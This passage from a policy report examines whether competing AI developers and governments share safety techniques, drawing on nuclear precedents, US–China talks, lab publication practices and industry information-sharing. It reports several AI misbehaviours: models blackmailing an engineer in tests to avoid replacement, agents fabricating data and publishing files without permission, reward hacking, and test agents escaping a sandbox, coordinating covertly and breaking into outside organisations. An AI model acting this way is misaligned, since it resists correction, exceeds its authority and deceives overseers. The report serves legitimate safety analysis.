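But these companies hardly competed. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices to cover their costs. A customer in Ohio couldn't switch to a supplier in Pennsylvania, so a company lost no sales by helping another run its reactors better. In the break-even condition, l was close to zero, so sharing was worthwhile however small the hazard it removed. The sharing continued after many states opened electricity generation to competition from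 the late 1990s, but even then each plant sold the same product into a large market where its neighbour's improvements had little effect on its income.

INPO is therefore good evidence that companies will share safety information when an accident anywhere hurts them all and nobody can use the information to take customers. AI developers compete for the same users and for a lead that may decide the race, so INPO is weak evidence that they would share too.

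Western and Soviet operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had revealed weaknesses in the design Chernobyl also used, but Soviet secrecy kept much of this from Chernobyl's operators. The association let members on both sides exchange event reports and inspect each other's plants. These were civilian power stations, so neither side gave away a military advantage.

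### Which AI safety methods could rival states share?

Several analysts have applied the nuclear record to AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes PALs as a precedent. The United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, but it has to do so without advancing Chinese AI. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting. It adds that cooperation will be easier later if experts start meeting now.

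Bucknall and colleagues look at the technical areas one by one. They consider four dangers:

- Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It could help one rival more than the other.
- It could expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas that officials or researchers have proposed for cooperation.

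| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about security or hardware | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend standards to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build more capable systems | More difficult |
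| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Methods that draw out a model's abilities may help a rival improve them | More difficult |

Verification is well suited to sharing between rivals because it can be limited to checking a claim a developer has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, to make hidden backdoors easier to find.

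Although measuring a model doesn't improve it, a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of it, and the methods for doing so can be valuable in themselves. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it. Tests for false or biased statements carry much less of this risk, as does work on making evaluations more reliable.

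RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree on protocols and disagree somewhat about technical work. The nuclear record gives some support to including verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The red and green lights at Los Alamos also confirmed one fact while hiding everything else.

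The areas that Bucknall and colleagues find easiest are also only loosely related to safety techniques. Learning how much computing power a rival has used can help both sides slow down together, but it doesn't make the rival's models safer to build. Methods for training a safer model aren't among the four areas, and they mention human feedback as a case where safety and performance improve together. They do think states could share techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without permission, if the techniques lower global risk and reveal nothing sensitive. They didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation in any area, and their ratings are judgments that no rival governments have yet tested.

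Researchers have been less cautious than governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Both countries can read whatever universities publish, so these collaborations are weak evidence of whether either state would share a method it could keep secret.

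### What the United States and China have agreed

When the two governments held their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the American team consisted of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If Ding is right that complex techniques pass between people who know each other's work, these delegations were poorly matched for sharing them. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

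The talks resumed under President Trump, who agreed with Xi in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was partly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Nuclear cooperation has lasted longest on this kind of threat. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

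At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. They also agreed on a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the terms don't define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

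In the two-developer model, this is an agreement to exchange warnings. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government has promised to share a method for making models safer. Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster Voice of America didn't expect the two to discuss technical cooperation, according to its report *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes giving any help look like a disadvantage.

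Bessent went slightly further in November, saying the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The risk would depend on what the two sides exchanged. An agreement on which dangers to test for is a protocol, the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues find easier. They worry more about the kind in which the two sides would show each other how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.

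Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed a human should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

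Even a channel for warnings needs rules about which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Companies would usually know about a break-in before officials did, so both governments would first have to make their own developers report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

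## What safety research do AI developers publish, and what do they keep back?

Governments can exchange only the knowledge they have, and a handful of companies develop most methods for making advanced AI safer. These companies choose what to publish, so their publication record is the best available test of whether developers gain by giving safety techniques away. The test is incomplete because outsiders must rely on staff and journalists for information about what the companies keep back.

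### What did the companies promise?

OpenAI made the most explicit promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards became more important. It committed itself to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

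OpenAI certainly publishes less than it used to. It left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI shares more safety research. It still publishes important methods, but Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that it should publish more of it.

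Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the Charter's promises to share safety research and to stop competing. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues. This is weaker than regular sharing, because OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun. Altman also says OpenAI will be open about changes to its principles, but he doesn't mention the Charter. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted the newer one's emphasis on giving everybody access to AI.

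Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capability research, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that late in 2023 a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Together these practices amount to differential technology development. But a remark by one employee isn't a public commitment, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

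Google DeepMind has given a reason for publishing that resembles the argument based on the models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI. They argue that developers need to agree on standards because competition could otherwise lead to a race to the bottom on safety, and they hope their paper will help build that agreement.

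### How much safety research do they publish?

The number of safety papers AI developers publish depends heavily on what researchers count as safety. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of less than one a month per company. Few or none of the papers dealt with systems that are safe by design or with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and the researchers didn't expect commercial incentives to do much to change this.

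*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader definition. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and compares five companies with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. High-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation were the subject of 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers. Only the universities still studied ethics and bias.

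Neither count shows what share of its safety work a company publishes. The number of papers might rise because a company has become more open or has hired more researchers. The counts also end before the latest models were released, and one important method can matter more than a hundred minor papers.

### Tools that rivals can use at once

Engineers at a rival company who read about a technique in a paper still have to build it. Some companies also release working tools, often with the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it.

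| Developer | Tool | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard | December 2023 | Checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers for harmful content |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Helps researchers inspect the internal workings of Google's Gemma 2 models |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | Sorts requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe |
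| Anthropic | Petri | October 2025 | Uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour in simulated conversations |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Judges content against a policy that the user writes |

Most of these tools are filters or tests. A filter sits outside the model, so a rival can install it without changing how it trains its own models, and releasing one reveals little about the developer's best systems. Meta and Alibaba also have a commercial reason to release filters, because businesses that run their open-weight models themselves need a way to block harmful answers. The tools are more useful against everyday harms and misuse than against a model that deceives its operators, although Petri and Gemma Scope can help researchers look for such deception.

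xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published little safety research of its own by the end of 2025, although it had put its chatbot's standing instructions online. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes its training methods in more detail than most American companies do. Its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, included safety tests that the first version in January had lacked.

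### System cards and safety plans

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Rivals mostly learn about problems from system cards, not techniques for fixing them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, describes a test in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. A rival that read this learned to test its own models for blackmail, but not how to prevent it.

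Developers publish similar warnings outside system cards. OpenAI has disclosed cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets the result its training rewards without doing what its developers intended. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, one of OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to look for historical data and made the data up when this failed. Another agent put files on the internet without permission so it could cite them in an answer.

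Companies decide what to include in their safety reports and when to publish them. OpenAI's web page of safety test results, launched in May 2025, shows only "a subset" of its evaluations (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*). Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July, about six weeks before its card. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

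Safety plans describe what a company intends to do as its models become more dangerous. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, though most of the measures in them remain voluntary. Anthropic now publishes its plans and its assessments separately. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for safety measures. Its Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, analyse a few catastrophic risks in more depth than its system cards do.

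Rivals can also learn from a published plan how a company will respond to them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took this as a sign of a race to the bottom. But the provision gives OpenAI another reason to help rivals adopt safeguards, since a careless rival could lead it to weaken its own.

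Safety plans can change quickly, so a rival can't rely on one for long. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and an upcoming model may have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

### Could a rival rebuild the technique?

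Three releases from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much a competitor can learn from a paper.

Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces most human judgments about harmful answers with a model's own, guided by 16 short written principles, in December 2022. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace people's ratings of harmfulness in otherwise ordinary training on human feedback. People still rate how helpful the answers are.

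Anthropic kept the trained model but released the principles and the prompts, which was enough for others to repeat the procedure. In February 2024, a team at Hugging Face repeated it with a small model from Mistral and published the code and data. Xue Zhang tried it in 2025 with Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta. Successful attacks on the model fell by about 41%, but its helpfulness fell by about 10% and it showed signs of degrading from training on its own output. The method depends on how well the model judges answers, so it should be easier for a large competitor to use than for a small laboratory.

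Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. The developers give a model the policy and a request, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also shown the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy from these examples and train on them, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final stage, they train the model further, using the second model's scores as the reward.

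OpenAI described these steps but didn't release its training examples or code. A competitor would have to write its own policy and generate its own examples, which seems manageable. In 2025, researchers led by a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz built a set of only 1,000 examples in a similar way and used it to train several existing reasoning models, including versions of DeepSeek's R1. The models' safety scores rose by 40% on average, while their reasoning scores fell by about 1%.

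Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are the hardest of the three to copy. These filters check requests and answers, and Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed by about 24% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

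A rival could follow the recipe, but it would have to generate its own examples and spend a long time attacking the result. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version. Anthropic has a good safety reason to keep the filters themselves secret, because attackers could practise on a copy. A 24% increase in costs would also put off a rival that didn't take the danger seriously. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that it said added only about 1%. If rivals can match that, the lower cost probably raises the chance of adoption (a in the break-even calculation) more than extra detail about the first version would have.

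### How Constitutional AI reached rivals

Constitutional AI is the clearest case of a published safety technique that rivals are known to have used. Google acknowledged using it in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, a year after the technique was published. Google used versions of its own content policy as the written principles, and had a model revise answers and choose between them. It reported that its overall approach, which included other training data, dealt with most of the harmful text it had identified without noticeably reducing helpfulness.

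Google researchers also tested the underlying idea. In one 2023 experiment, a model trained on an AI model's judgments gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained on human ratings. Anthropic thus got an independent check of its idea from a much larger competitor, though not a typical one, since Google had invested in Anthropic that year and stood to gain from its success.

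DeepSeek's use of the constitutional approach is less reassuring. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company said it had used the approach where it couldn't check answers automatically, with the model's own votes as feedback. It reported better performance in subjective evaluations, which depend on judgments of quality, but didn't claim that the approach had made the model less dangerous.

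Constitutional AI is a dual-use technique, because a developer can write principles that reduce harm or principles that promote anything else users like. If DeepSeek used it only to improve quality, Anthropic gave a competitor a faster and cheaper way to train models without making them safer. DeepSeek's account is too brief to show whether it did.

Rivals also used data that Anthropic published. Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, partly on Anthropic's collection of human judgments about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. Such data is easier to adopt than a method because it needs no new engineering, but it soon goes out of date.

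### Why is adoption so hard to see?

These cases are known only because the companies that used the techniques said so. Nobody keeps a public record of which safety methods each developer uses. A company that borrows a method may change it, rename it or leave it out of its report, and companies now disclose less about training in their reports than they once did. The known cases therefore probably leave out a lot of adoption, but they don't show how much.

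Similar safeguards don't prove that one company borrowed from another either. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology and a second model that examines them more closely. This resembles the classifiers Anthropic had released a few months earlier. But content filters are an old idea and the companies faced the same problem, so OpenAI could easily have come up with its design alone. If it would have done so without Anthropic's publication, that publication did little to reduce the risk.

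A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, even without publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses doubt that they reach developers in China this way. If they don't, publishing helps distant rivals most, and their use of a technique is also the hardest to check.

Published safety methods don't help when a company's accidents aren't caused by a lack of methods. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the model that restored old instructions, including one telling the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people. By then, its rivals had published a lot of research on training models to avoid hateful answers. Better testing would probably have helped xAI more than another technique.

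Shah and colleagues try to choose methods that are easy to adopt. Because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they focus on measures that developers can quickly add to current training systems. A method that required a new kind of model might be safer in theory, but rivals would be unlikely to switch to it during a race.

Trust also matters. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote to his old colleagues in late 2026 that Anthropic couldn't easily lead rivals by example after alienating them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He thought rivals also needed communication and shared standards. This is one former employee's opinion, but it fits nuclear history, where scientists shared complex methods only after building trust.

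### What do they keep back?

The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. The restrictions apply to generative AI in general, and the report doesn't show how many safety papers they have delayed.

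The harm from a delay depends on when it falls. In Gan's worst scenario, three quarters of a lab's hazard comes in the last 3 of 18 months. A six-month embargo that ended by month 15 would then lose at most a quarter of the good a technique could do at a rival, while one covering the last six months would lose at least three quarters. A rule that does little harm in an ordinary year could therefore do serious harm close to a breakthrough, so a sensible embargo would exempt urgent safety findings.

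Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how freely they could publish safety research. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk, but added that he might be better than his colleagues at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval required a growing number of steps, and that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful systems, had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024.

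A lead researcher at Anthropic said that staff were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Anthropic says in a public document on how it handles risk that it shares "some" of its research on future dangers on two blogs. Blogs like these are probably the easiest way to publish more, because they can carry short and uncertain results, and many findings never justify the months a full paper would take.

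These accounts all come from a few people who were willing to talk. They make it very likely that every leading company withholds some of its safety research, but they can't show whether a company withholds a tenth of that research or most of it.

### Why keep safety research secret?

Developers have many reasons unrelated to competition for not publishing safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that lack of time and the routine nature of much engineering work probably explain most unpublished safety research. Some secrecy also protects the public. A company that finds a way around a released model's safeguards shouldn't publish instructions, and publishing early results can cause false alarms.

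Publishing safety research could also affect future models, because developers train them on internet text that includes papers about AI systems that deceive people. Models might learn to behave as these papers describe, a danger that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has called "self-fulfilling misalignment". Developers could filter the papers out of their training data, and Turner doubts that researchers would achieve much by censoring themselves.

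Withholding research for commercial reasons is more troubling, and the essay calls it "safety hoarding". A company may want to be known as the only safe developer, especially among business customers. It may want to keep a method that also makes its product more useful, such as a way to prevent reward hacking, which spoils a coding assistant's work. If it expects stricter laws, a secret method could help it comply sooner than its rivals. And if a method is too expensive to use, the company may not publish it, so that nobody asks why the company isn't using it.

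These motives are plausible, but the essay has little evidence that they drive decisions at AI companies. Its best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and some feared that the data would reveal how their AI models worked. One complained that many companies around San Francisco were repeatedly collecting the same data.

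Car companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than AI developers do. Regulators can keep an unsafe self-driving car off the road, so the company that solves safety first can sell first. A crash also mainly harms one company and the people involved. Crash data is therefore more like an ordinary trade secret than a technique for preventing a global catastrophe would be.

A commenter on the essay, a business customer, wrote that buyers care about everyday failures but have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe from their own supplier, because that risk falls on everyone whichever supplier they choose. The commenter also asked why customers who did care would reward a company for doing safety research but not for publishing it. The essay's author replied, and the commenter agreed, that the two kinds of failure overlap. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power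 to unauthorised tasks wastes the customer's money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

If the commenter is right that buyers won't pay for protection against catastrophe, companies should lose least by sharing techniques that provide it. By the break-even figures in section 2, removing 0.2 of hazard can justify lowering the company's chance of winning by 9 points, and customers would barely notice that competitors had the technique too. A method that stops everyday reward hacking might justify a loss of only half a point, and lost sales could easily lower the company's chance by more than that. But companies would also have little reason to develop protection that customers won't pay for.

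Another commenter thought that companies would by default withhold work on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems that can do more than they can, because it is also useful for building better systems. Such work may be a large part of the companies' safety research. Its usefulness for building better systems is consistent with the results of Ren and colleagues, who found that a benchmark used in this area tracked general capability more closely than any other safety benchmark in their table. The essay recommends publishing safety research by default, but its author had only a tentative suggestion for such work, which was that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to release.

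The essay also considers whether secrecy might have benefits. If companies can't copy each other's safety methods, each has to employ its own safety team. That team may understand the methods better, and employing it leaves fewer resources for capability research. In the research model in section 5, developers did more safety research when they kept everything secret, but the total hazard was still twice as high. Secrecy would have to slow capability research greatly to offset this.

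### Does sharing pay?

In the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). This is the backlash argument from section 2 for a common interest in safety, made by a company that the backlash would hurt. It is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's has 93 pages of them.

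The same company's openness has also brought it bad press. After it reported the blackmail test and other alarming behaviour in May 2025, many news articles attacked Claude. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought it sad that the press had punished the only company openly publishing such work. Another disagreed about one of the behaviours, saying that Anthropic had presented it as a feature. In that case, Claude had contacted the authorities about users it thought were breaking the law. But Anthropic's system card called the behaviour a "concerning" extreme.

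The following month, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, along with its code. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other options, so these rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people in practice. They do show that the problem in the first report was common across developers. It had looked specific to Anthropic because only Anthropic had published it. A developer can reduce the harm a warning does to its own reputation by testing its rivals' models at the same time.

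Companies' choices broadly fit the break-even condition. They release filters and tests, which they lose little by sharing, and are slower to release work that would help a competitor's product. Anthropic published Constitutional AI three months before it launched Claude, when it had no customers to lose. But other motives would lead companies to publish much the same work. Openness helps them hire researchers, who like to publish, and papers impress governments that are deciding how strictly to regulate.

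Separating these explanations would require cases in which a company published a safety technique despite expecting to lose customers and having little else to gain. The Anthropic employee's account of the company's policy implies that such cases exist, but the public record contains no clear one. Anthropic also says it is willing to withhold capability to keep the field safer. It has restricted the use of its Claude Fable 5 model for frontier AI development, saying it feared helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. That reason is consistent with concern about a shared risk, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's position in the race.

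An outside auditor could learn more about what companies keep back than further interviews would reveal. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that auditors bound by confidentiality could see all of a company's safety research and certify that it shares the critical parts. They could also see whether the withheld work is mostly findings that would help everyone or mostly unfinished work that nobody had time to write up. The auditors would first need to agree on what counts as safety research, and a company could keep a useful method secret by labeling it capability research.

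## What do AI developers tell each other in private, and what does the law allow?

A company that doesn't want to publish a safety finding can still share it with rivals in confidence. This suits findings that would help attackers or aren't complete enough for a paper, and it lets the company choose which rivals get them. But competition authorities distrust private dealings between competitors because cartels rely on them, so companies have to consider the legal risk as well as the risk of losing ground in the race.

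### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-documented private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025, all six of its members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Example | What a rival can do with it |
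|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Test its own models for the same flaw |
| Threats | Signs that a hacking group is trying to steal a model | Watch for the same group |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help build weapons or act without supervision | Look for the ability in its own models and prepare safeguards |

Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on competition law, that few details of how an exchange works are public. Members' technical experts and lawyers worked with the Frontier Model Forum for about a year to define what the agreement should cover. The Forum then set up a confidential channel. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as blocking attacks, testing models and safety research, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief on sharing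 and reporting. The Forum had already tried briefings based on published work. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on misuse of its models, the Forum told researchers at the other companies.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols" (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In its May brief, the Forum said the exchange had led to real improvements at member companies. These are all the Forum's own claims. It doesn't describe any flaw that one company fixed because another reported it. It also doesn't give figures for how much each member contributed, so the six companies may contribute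 equally, or one or two may do most of the sharing.

The agreement mostly covers warnings, so each exchange gives a rival only a narrow and temporary benefit. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" suggests that companies have shared some methods too, but the Forum hasn't explained what they were. A training method that makes models less deceptive would be hard to fit into any of the three categories. A company that learns of a weakness can still build its own fix, because the permitted uses include creating artificial training data for that purpose.

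A developer that warns rivals about a dangerous capability can also reveal that the capability is within reach. This risk is probably small among six companies whose capabilities are already similar, and larger if the Forum admits developers that are further behind.

Membership is a bigger limitation. Neither SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) nor any startup is a member, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law journal Just Security. The Forum plans a trial with other frontier AI companies. Since most of the danger may come from the least careful developer, adding one careless company could do more good than a fuller exchange among the six current members.

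### Sharing information or reporting an incident?

The Forum's May brief separates this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government that something has gone wrong. Sharing is continuous and runs among all participants, while a company files a report only after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum wants near misses to stay mainly within voluntary sharing. It also argues that taking part in an exchange shouldn't create a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

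That is probably true, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. Under the arrangement they prefer, regulators could fail to learn of the near misses that come before a serious accident. American nuclear operators also share reports of near misses in private, but a strong regulator oversees them and INPO inspects their plants. The Forum has not described any check on what members do with a warning.

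### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging warnings and ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published the results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Claude was good at putting its operator's instructions ahead of a user's, but jailbreaks worked on it more often than on OpenAI's reasoning models.

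Neither company had to reveal much. They switched off some of the safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't block the tests, but the models were already on sale and the testers didn't need the weights or training methods. Each company therefore gave up almost no competitive advantage. Each got a second opinion, and because both published at the same time, neither looked uniquely unsafe.

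Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a possible weakness. If a rival finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it before anyone gets hurt. But access to an unreleased model would also show the rival how capable the next product will be and roughly when to expect it, and competition authorities don't want rivals to exchange that information.

Mint has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a deal to stress-test each other's models, so the exercise may become routine. Even then, the testers would mostly find problems, and a company that learns its model is too easy to jailbreak doesn't learn how its rival made a more resistant one.

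### What companies disclosed after their agents broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on about 1,200 AI agents. About 95% of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents escaped the test's closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Reuters later reported that an agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

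Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A developer can't warn its rivals about an accident it hasn't noticed, so any private warning channel depends on each company being able to detect what its own systems are doing.

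OpenAI published its report on August 26, alongside reports by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how the supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. METR could describe the agents' reasoning, which suggests that OpenAI gave it records that outsiders don't normally see.

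These reports give rivals an unusually detailed warning. Any developer running similar tests now has reason to check whether agents it believes are isolated can reach each other, and whether they can find out how it scores them. Because the reports are public, developers outside the Forum can read them too.

Anthropic made its own disclosure at the end of July. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package written by its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If Anthropic had noticed the earliest breaches at once and privately warned its competitors, OpenAI could have checked its own test environment before July. The Forum's latest public account of its channel dates from May,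 so it can't show whether the channel carried any such warning.

Private contact increased after the incidents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). He compared this work to cooperation between airlines but didn't say what the companies were telling each other.

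In late July, a group including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open tools. A July bill by Senator Mark Warner would create a framework for testing advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press.

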